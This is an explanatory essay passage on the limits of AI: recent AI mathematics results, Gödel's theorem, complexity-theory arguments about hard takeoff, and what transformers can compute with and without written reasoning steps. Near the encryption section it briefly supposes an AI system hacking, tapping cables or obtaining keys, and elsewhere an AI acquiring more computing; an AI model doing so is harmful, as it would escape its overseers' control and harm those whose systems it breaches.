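Meanwhile, AI systems have become good at much mathematics that doesn't involve self-reference. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the level saturated.

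The 97.6% is OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 43 problems, two of them public, so the score would match solving 40 of the 41 private ones. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. More importantly, the test grades only final answers, submitted as short pieces of code, and not proofs, so a model can sometimes get the right answer by a numerical shortcut. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for such shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

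Scores are far lower on unsolved problems that require a complete proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a model must produce a proof or disproof that the Lean proof checker accepts. With one attempt and $300 of computing per problem, Astra solved two and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary research, because a proof may rely on results that nobody has yet translated into Lean. One 18-page AI proof of an Erdős conjecture took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

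The largest set of claims came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result used, on average, as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

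It is still unclear how many of the results are correct. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one of them, which the other two relied on, had a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen more. On 29 November, about 42% of the main results still had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among those without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*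 (2026).

Even a Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. A person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one, and the Lean proof may differ from the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge studied OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean code doesn't match the written proof, although Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution.

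On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems must take to solve. The disproof had passed a Lean check but not outside review when Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* appeared later that month. OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, but it has not released the proof, so outsiders can't assess it.

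### Why incompleteness has so little to do with this

Gödel's theorem could not have ruled out any of these results. A proof that Lean accepts is a proof in a formal system, so its conclusion is not one of the statements that the system leaves undecided. A program that tried every possible proof in order of length would eventually find all the provable statements without any insight, though it would take impractically long to reach anything interesting. Gödel's theorem does not determine whether a machine can find a proof in a reasonable time.

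Human mathematicians are in the same position, since almost everything they publish could in principle be derived from the usual axioms of set theory. The best-known question those axioms don't settle is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Gödel showed that the axioms can't disprove it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it. Settling it would take a new axiom, and set theorists still disagree about which one to accept.

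The new results don't refute Lucas either. He could accept all 722 manuscripts and still say that the model has a Gödel sentence. But writing out that sentence would require a description of the whole model, and no mathematician is trying to find out whether the sentence is true.

Incompleteness isn't needed to explain the failures either. Some of the problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve may have no proof from the usual axioms, but nobody has shown this for any of them. In Epoch's main test on the Erdős problems, every unsuccessful attempt ended because the model ran out of budget.

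## Problems that can be solved but take too long

Some problems are decidable but would take too long to solve in practice. Computational complexity theory classifies solvable problems by how quickly the work grows as the input gets longer. Several writers have used its results to argue that AI can never become very much more capable than people.

### How fast the work grows

The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications, so doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the work. Growth in the work is *polynomial* if the work stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is *exponential* if each extra unit of length multiplies the work by a fixed factor. For example, a lock with *n* on-off switches has 2ⁿ possible settings. If only one setting opens the lock and the only way to find it is to try them all, each added switch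 doubles the search.

The largest supercomputers do roughly 10¹⁸ steps a second. At that speed, an *n*³ method finishes in about a trillionth of a second for *n* = 100. The 2ⁿ search goes like this:

| *n* | Time for 2ⁿ steps at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 1.2 seconds |
| 70 | 20 minutes |
| 80 | 14 days |
| 90 | 39 years |
| 100 | 40,000 years |

If a method takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of length *n*, a machine a thousand times faster adds only about 10 to the longest input it can handle in a given time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. With a method that takes *n*² steps, the same speedup allows inputs about 32 times longer.

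### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time, on every input. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, the travelling salesman problem is to decide whether some route visits every city on a list and returns to the start in less than a given distance, such as 10,000 km. It is in NP because anyone who has such a route can prove it by adding up the distances. Another standard example is 3-SAT, in which the input is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true", each with three parts, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies them all.

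Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the reverse is true, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe it isn't (P ≠ NP), but nobody has claimed the million-dollar prize offered since 2000 for a proof.

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast program for it would give a fast program for every problem in NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability problems like 3-SAT are NP-hard, by showing how to translate the steps of checking any proposed solution into a list of true-or-false conditions. Richard Karp did the same for about twenty other problems the next year, and researchers have since added thousands, including the travelling salesman problem. If P ≠ NP, no program solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time on every input. This would be a fundamental limit, but it rests on a conjecture,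 whereas the halting theorem is proved.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT takes fully exponential time. Even if the disproof survives outside review, it would not settle whether P equals NP, because the hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. 3-SAT might still need something like 2 to the power of √*n* steps, which eventually outgrows every polynomial but is only about a thousand at *n* = 100.

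### The argument against very powerful AI

In two guest posts for the novelist Charlie Stross, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam used this kind of growth to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which each AI designs a better one until, almost at once, the result is far beyond human ability. Naam argued that interesting problems rarely scale linearly. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since chemists began simulating molecules in the 1950s, yet the simulations are still hard because even the fastest and crudest methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. Hertling (2014) praised the posts and then tried to rebut them in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*.

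If the work of designing a mind also grows with the square of the mind's ability, a mind twice as able takes four times the work. Naam wrote that in this case, an AI twice as able as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as able as itself.

The 70% seems to be √2 ÷ 2. Twice the work yields √2, or about 1.41, times the ability, and 1.41 is 70% of 2. But this assumes that the team could only build a mind as able as itself, whereas in the example it built one twice as able. From that starting point, twice the work yields 2 × √2, or about 2.83, times the team's ability, which is 141% of the AI's own. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern objects more simply, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, that the AI could reach 100% by copying itself.

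Naam's broader conclusion can still hold despite this. If each machine works for the same length of time and starts from scratch, the abilities run 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and never pass 4. A chart in his second post, made by one of his readers, shows that abilities level off in this way under almost every kind of non-linear difficulty. But if each machine adds to its predecessors' work, quadratic difficulty gives steady growth, with neither a ceiling nor an explosion. Gwern also objects that the post assumes a fixed amount of computing, when a capable AI could presumably get more.

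Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a looser version of the argument, which Gwern quotes. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so mathematicians working at the limits of what computers can solve need never run out of work. Myhrvold argued that intelligence is likewise a huge collection of tasks of differing complexity, and he expected many of them to stay out of reach of automation. He gave chess and Go as examples of tasks AI had already mastered. Gwern points out that these examples weaken his argument, because on boards of unlimited size both games are computationally hard in the same sense that he thought would protect mathematicians.

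Gwern reconstructs the argument as a series of steps: most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse; an agent can solve such tasks only when they are small; the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals; it therefore gains only slightly more than they do; and that small advantage makes little difference in the long run. The conclusion depends on every step, and he thinks each is doubtful or false.

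### Worst cases, typical cases and near misses

The chain starts from NP-hardness, which concerns programs that must be exactly right on every input. Relaxing either requirement can make an enormous difference.

In the travelling salesman problem, thirty cities allow about 4 × 10³⁰ different round trips, and a supercomputer listing them at 10¹⁸ a second would need 140,000 years. Yet Gwern reports that people have solved problems of up to 85,900 cities exactly, where the number of round trips has more than 386,000 digits. Good solvers avoid listing every trip by proving that whole groups of routes are too long and discarding them together. No known method guarantees that every map of 85,900 cities is manageable, but these successes show that the size of a problem is a poor guide to whether anyone can solve it.

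The same is true of satisfiability. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen, whose program turned a satellite-scheduling task into conditions on 19.89 million true-or-false variables and found a solution in 14.5 seconds. Trying every combination would take 2 to the power of 19.89 million attempts, but the task had a lot of structure the program could use. Solvers of the same general type can fail on randomly generated 3-SAT problems with about a thousand variables and about 4.3 conditions per variable.

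Many users don't need the best answer either. By 2007, researchers had found a route for a "world tour" of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. They could establish this without finding the shortest route, because one can prove separately that no route is shorter than a certain length. But approximation doesn't always help. In 3-SAT, guessing at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average, and guaranteeing any fixed improvement on that is itself NP-hard, even when all the conditions can be satisfied at once.

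Naam included some kinds of protein folding among his exponentially hard problems, but later results have weakened this example more than his others. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and in standard simplified models, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard. But in a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes with a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement for many proteins.

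AlphaFold succeeded without solving the NP-hard problem. It learned from many thousands of structures that biologists had already measured and from the sequences of related proteins, and it does worse on proteins with few known relatives. Its task was also easier than folding arbitrary chains, because a natural protein usually has to fold reliably inside a cell, so evolution has tended to remove chains whose best shape is hard to find. AlphaFold predicts the finished shape, which is mostly what biologists wanted, without simulating how the chain gets there. Naam may still be right about how much computation an exact simulation of folding would take.

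Gwern also suggests getting around a hard problem by changing it. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor.

### Speed and small advantages

Complexity theory ignores constant factors, so a program that takes 5*n*² steps is in the same class as one that takes 5,000*n*², even though the second needs 1,000 times as many. Better code and specialised chips can make a program faster by several factors of ten. Gwern argues that this is more than a "slight" lead, because it lets the best agent handle inputs two or ten times larger than its rivals can.

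This is true for polynomial methods but not for the 2ⁿ search. Going from *n* = 60 to *n* = 120 there would take about 10¹⁸ times more computing, which better chips will not provide. Naam's picture of a wall is accurate for brute force, so its importance depends on how often brute force is the only option. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that P ≠ NP would plausibly constrain brains just as much as computers. To outdo people, machines would need only better rules of thumb than those we evolved, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

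The later steps in the argument concern how much a small lead is worth, which complexity theory doesn't address. Gwern's best example is chess. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo's in 2016 was 3358. The standard rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Gwern also compares animals by their number of neurons. Humans have about 113 times as many as cats, and he thinks the returns to each extra neuron must have diminished, but humans still ended up controlling the planet.

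Races and chess matches reward whoever is ahead, even slightly, but other tasks don't. For those tasks, the travelling-salesman figures also support the other side of the argument. If existing methods already come within 0.05% of the best route, no intelligence can shorten the route by more than 0.05%. Gwern replies that a shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of waste from its routes would have a major advantage, since its profit margin is only a few per cent, but this would help the company compete with its rivals without transforming shipping.

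He also notes that an AI can matter without solving harder problems than people do. A person needs fifteen years or more of training to become a world-class Go player, whereas a second copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, requires only another computer.

We can't conclude from NP-hardness that AI won't become extremely powerful, but it doesn't follow that AI will. Gwern thinks that anyone arguing that computing resources will limit AI has to do much more detailed work, linking computing and data to performance on actual tasks and then to economic or military results.

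### Is learning itself intractable?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious argument. It claims to prove that building a human-like mind by learning from data is intractable, whatever the learning method.

A hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has perfect data. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. She can use any method, including those not yet invented, and she is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than a given size K that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance.

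The program only has to do very slightly better than chance. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them would be human-like in a given situation, so picking at random succeeds 1% of the time. Let *n* be the length of the description of the situation. The program's margin over 1% can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 over a fixed power of *n*. With *n* = 1,000 and a margin of 1/*n*², a success rate of 1.0001% would be enough. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success meets a similar standard.

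The proof works by reduction, like the proof that no tool can always compare two programs. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples, each a string of *n* bits with a one-bit answer, and promises that either some fast program of at most a given size always gets the answer right, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The problem is to tell which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard.

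Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the examples, treating each string as a "situation" and each answer as a "behaviour".
2. Test the program that it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

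If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find something better than chance in one of its attempts, and if none exists, there is nothing to find. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. That is impossible if randomness doesn't make NP problems easy. This conjecture is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, and the argument needs it because the procedure uses random samples.

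Van Rooij and colleagues think this refutes claims that human-level AI is inevitable. They consider it astronomically unlikely that anyone will build such a system in the next few decades, and call present systems "decoys" that look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They apply the same argument to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would be intractable.

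Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. In the informal account, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, D can be any distribution from which a program can draw samples quickly. The proof needs this generality because the procedure above gives the learning method whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and a method that works on human behaviour might fail on those. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such distribution, which has been well known in outline since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the distributions that fast methods can't learn from.

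Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, for example, and this alone excludes most of the distributions the proof allows. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of ignoring this structure to calling one particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-hard.

He also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks machines already do. The mathematics doesn't depend on D being about minds, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, and conclude that learning to label them is intractable. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. A similar substitution would imply that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

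One might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour must include some unlearnable parts, because people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper. For instance, a person might encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learner could predict the output. Guerzhoy replies that this isn't an interesting failure, and that learning might become easier if the data included the person's written working. One could add that another human couldn't predict those messages either, so a machine that failed to would still be human-level. A successful repair would need to describe human behaviour in precise mathematical terms and show that no learning method suits it the way certain networks suit images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that such a repair is impossible, or that he has proved human behaviour to be learnable.

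A later article by van Rooij and Guest, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, restates the theorem as established and doesn't discuss the objection. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces a human-level mind. In a footnote, they allow that AI systems may mimic people on well-defined tasks, and say the theorem concerns performance across every domain.

Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like AI. Even without that objection, the theorem, like the one about multiplication, doesn't specify the length at which difficulties begin, and the situations people deal with are limited in length.

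### Where hardness can be relied on

If P ≠ NP, some general methods are out of reach for machines of any design, including AI systems, and more computing barely helps where exhaustive search is the only method. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem is provably complex, and it sees little room to challenge this argument on its own terms. But the argument covers infinitely many possible statements, and mathematicians care about particular ones. One of the paper's case studies is the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s that an automated prover settled in 1996.

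A problem is most dependably hard when someone has chosen it to be hard, as in encryption. A common kind of encryption uses a secret key of 128 random bits, and trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at 10¹⁸ a second would take about eleven trillion years. The workarounds that help with delivery routes don't work here. Because the key is random, the typical case is as hard as any other. An approximate key is useless, and the attacker can't swap the problem for an easier one, at least not by mathematics.

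All of this depends on unproved assumptions. Almost all practical encryption requires P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP is not sufficient. It guarantees only that some inputs are hard, and encryption needs hard inputs that a computer can produce on demand. The security of the 128-bit key also depends on there being no method much faster than trying the keys. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Nobody has proved that this is hard, and most experts doubt that it is NP-hard. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would factor large numbers in polynomial time on a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published replacements based on problems for which no fast quantum method is known.

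The one-time pad needs no such assumption. Its key is random, as long as the message and never reused, so every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well. Even unlimited computing power would not reveal which one the sender wrote. Few people use the one-time pad because sharing such long keys is inconvenient.

Even good encryption protects only against attacks on the mathematics. Edward Snowden's leaks, as Gwern recounts, revealed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped the private cables between data centres, and obtained keys by legal order or by hacking. An AI system could use some of the same methods, none of which requires a fast way to factor large numbers.

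## What a transformer can compute, with and without written steps

The limits on halting, proof and search apply to every kind of program, while a design limit applies to only one kind. In 1969, almost fifty years before the transformer, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published the classic example in *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest neural networks.

A perceptron tests whether a picture made of black and white points has some property. Each of its detectors responds to a pattern in some of the points. The perceptron multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights, and a theorem guarantees that training will find weights that work if any exist.

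Minsky and Papert proved that for some properties, no choice of weights and threshold works. One is parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd. In the smallest case, there are two points with a detector for each, with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t*. The perceptron should output "yes" when exactly one point is black, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. It should output "no" when neither is black, so *t* can't be below 0. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both points are black. For larger pictures, at least one detector has to cover every point. Minsky and Papert also proved that if each detector covers only a limited number of points, no perceptron can determine whether figures of every size are in one piece.

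A second layer removes the difficulty with parity. In the first layer, one unit responds when at least one point is black, another when at least two are, and so on. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracting those of the even-numbered ones gives 1 for an odd number of black points and 0 for an even number.

Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers gave a network more power. But nobody then had a good way to train such networks, and Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgment" was that the extension was "sterile". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called backpropagation and used it to train layered networks to compute parity, among other tasks. Minsky and Papert's theorems about perceptrons are still true, but their judgement about layered networks, which they had not proved, was wrong.

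### One pass through a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, for every token, the model takes a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones (this is called attention) and then transforms the result. It does this for all the tokens at the same time, but the layers run one after another. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, has 28 layers. If a question is ten times as long, the model does at least ten times as much arithmetic, but still in 28 layers.

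This is why theorists compare transformers with circuits, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains. A circuit is a network of gates that each perform a simple operation on 0s and 1s, such as checking whether all inputs are 1. The circuit's depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output. *TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for inputs of any length and their number of gates grows only polynomially with input length. The gates may have any number of inputs, and they include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

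In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass is in TC0. Roughly, this is because circuits with majority gates can add a long list of short numbers in a fixed depth, so they can compute the averages in attention, and the rest of each layer is easier. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be computed by a circuit of fixed depth, whatever its weights.

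TC0 still contains many problems, including parity, sorting and multiplying long numbers. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that a transformer of moderate width can multiply without writing out steps if its internal numbers have enough bits.

Like that result, Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes *log precision*, meaning that the number of bits in each stored number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. With a fixed number of bits, the limit tightens to AC0, the class for circuits without majority gates, which can't compute parity, according to Xu and Sato (2026) in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with fixed-precision numbers and no information about token positions. These can recognise "exactly five *a*s" but not "more *a*s than *b*s",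 because rounding stops their sums from registering further tokens after a certain point.

### Five cups

A shell game probably lies outside TC0. Five cups stand in a row, someone rearranges them *n* times, and the task is to give the final order. For example:

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the 1st and 2nd cups | B A C D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
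| Swap the 2nd and 4th cups | E C A B D |
| Swap the 1st and 5th cups | D C A B E |

A transformer that is allowed to write out its steps can produce the right-hand column one line at a time. Each line depends only on the line before it and one shuffle. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible shuffles, so a lookup table with 14,400 entries covers every step, however long the sequence of shuffles is.

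Without written working, the transformer has to give the last line straight after reading the list of shuffles. One method is to replace each pair of successive shuffles with the single shuffle that has the same effect. Each round of this halves the list, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly but has no upper limit, whereas the number of layers is fixed.

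With only two cups, there is a shortcut. Each shuffle either swaps the cups or leaves them alone, so the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A more complicated shortcut works for four cups. Nobody has found a fixed-depth shortcut for five, and in 1986 David Barrington proved that finding one would give a shortcut for every problem in a larger class, *NC1*. These are the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

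Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NC1 are not in TC0, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than NP. So the claim that no transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily many shuffles in one pass depends on a conjecture.

The claim also doesn't concern any particular number of shuffles. If a round of pairing took three layers, a 60-layer network would have enough depth for about a million shuffles. If a model of that size lost track after fifty shuffles, the cause would be what it had learned, not TC0.

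In 2024 Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass, without relying on an unproven conjecture. The limit is for a task in which the network must apply a chain of functions one after another. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt would have to be for the limit to affect real models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the number of tokens would have more than 10³⁴ digits.

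### What written steps add

When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token takes another pass through the layers, and that pass can use everything written so far. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in *t* steps, where *t* is at least the length of the input, then some transformer can solve it by writing about *t* tokens. The transformer records what the machine does at each step and uses that record to work out what is on the current square of tape. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes *t* tokens, taking roughly *t*² steps because each token may depend on all the earlier ones.

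For an input of length *n*, this gives:

| Written tokens | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still at most TC0 |
| About *n* | Everything a Turing machine can do in about *n* steps, and perhaps more |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that transformers also gain from smaller increases in tokens than those between these rows. Raising any reasonable budget of at least *n* tokens to a power slightly above 1, for example from *n* to *n*^1.01, makes some problem solvable that was not solvable before.

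Their proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965), which shows that a Turing machine can solve more problems if it has sufficiently more time. Translating between machine steps and written tokens loses some efficiency each way, so the theorem directly shows only that a model can solve more problems with a budget of *t*⁹ tokens than with *t*. Le and colleagues narrowed this gap with a proof by contradiction. Padding an input with meaningless stars makes it longer, which increases the token budget. They used this to show that if raising some budget to the power 1.01 added nothing, each further small increase would also add nothing, up to the ninth power, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem. The result assumes log precision, but it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or on TC0 being smaller than NC1.

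That assumption matters here too. In the fixed-precision transformers that Ahvonen and colleagues studied, the output either ends or falls into a loop in which no token appears twice. A finite set of logical formulas could produce the same output without generating it step by step, so writing out steps gives these transformers no extra computational power.

Developers can also remove the one-pass limit without writing, by feeding the network's internal numbers back in as input for another round. Xu and Sato proved that this can take far fewer rounds than writing takes tokens. For the cups, a number of rounds proportional to log *n* is enough, since each round can combine many pairs at once, but a chain of thought of about log *n* tokens stays within TC0. The network has to be wider, because its internal numbers must hold many partial results at once. Xu and Sato also showed that, under standard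 assumptions, a model that writes tokens chosen at random can estimate the number of solutions to some problems where deterministic looping can't.

Kurtulush measured the effect of written steps on three models from 2024. He sampled 800 questions from each of several standard tests and asked each model to answer them twice, once almost immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. The percentages of correct answers were:

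| | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 → 74 | 5 → 63 | 69 → 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23 → 91 | 17 → 84 | 74 → 79 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 40 → 94 | 32 → 87 | 82 → 84 |

Written steps helped most where one calculation feeds into the next, as the theory suggests. But GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and no theorem shows that eight steps are too many for a network with 28 layers. The low scores for immediate answers must therefore come mainly from what the network learned in training. On a programming test called HumanEval, though, written steps cut Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 74% to 46%.

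### What training finds

All the results about chain of thought so far are about what a transformer can *represent*. They show that suitable weights exist, which someone could in principle set by hand. Training a perceptron is guaranteed to find suitable weights if there are any, but there is no such guarantee for transformers.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines what a transformer can learn from short examples and then do correctly on longer ones, an ability called *length generalisation*. It uses an idealised learner that sees every correct example up to some length and chooses a transformer that fits them all, preferring simple ones. Earlier researchers had shown that this learner succeeds on any task that can be programmed in C-RASP, a small language whose programs count how many earlier tokens meet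 some condition and compare the counts. In experiments, real transformers tended to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP could express and to fail on those it couldn't.

Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional information, every yes-or-no problem that C-RASP programs with written steps can solve is in TC0. So written steps let a transformer go beyond TC0 in principle, but not if it has to learn them in a way that reliably extends to longer inputs. If the five-cup problem is outside TC0, as most theorists believe, no training length is enough to guarantee that the learner will be correct at every greater length.

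The difficulty is in finding the right information at each step. To write the 500th line of the cups table, the model has to find the 500th shuffle in the list, and transformers don't reliably learn to find things by position. Copying arbitrary text is hard for similar reasons. Finding the latest value of something that has changed several times is also hard, because the old values are still in the text.

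Kraus and colleagues found a format that avoids both problems. They gave each position a unique marker, or *signpost*, that the model can repeat in its working. They also had the model record changes ("from 0 to 1") instead of values. The model can then find a square's current value by counting. For example, if a square began at 0 and has changed to 1 three times and back to 0 twice, it must now hold 1. With an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine, and the length of its working is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

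The format of the written steps matters even for parity, which is in TC0. In the version that works, a model given 1101 writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. The model never has to look up a particular digit.

They tested these ideas on a six-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of up to 30 tokens. On parity, the new format worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary written solution failed. With signposts, the model could track five shuffled objects at 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved this further. These results come from the three best of seven random starts. Adding signposts to the examples in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

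It is unclear how far the ceiling applies to commercial models. Ordinary training differs from the idealised learner, and a real model can read only a fixed number of tokens, so it needs only a finite number of signposts. Kraus and colleagues point out that half as many signposts as there are tokens in the context window would be enough, but they leave open how ordinary training could get a model to use them reliably.

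Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, seem at first to contradict the ceiling. They proved, for the same kind of learner, that transformers with written steps can learn to do anything a Turing machine can, with a fixed vocabulary. But for general inputs they needed a special way of encoding the distance between tokens. Without it, they showed, C-RASP programs with written steps can't even recognise palindromes. (If the input is just one letter repeated, no special encoding is necessary. The ceiling survives because there is only one such input of each length, and TC0 allows a separate circuit for each length with the answer built in.)

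In their special encoding, the model writes filler tokens until the total length of the text, written in binary, spells out part of the input. It can then treat the input as a set of numbers and calculate by counting up and down. This is enough for a proof, but an input of 20 letters would need more than two million filler tokens before the calculation began. Kraus and colleagues add that nobody has yet trained a language model with this encoding.

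In small experiments, though, the encoding greatly improved accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of up to 100 tokens for tasks such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications in binary. With the encoding, accuracy was 100% at up to three times the training length. Without it, accuracy was between 64% and 95% at the training lengths and below 1% on longer sequences.

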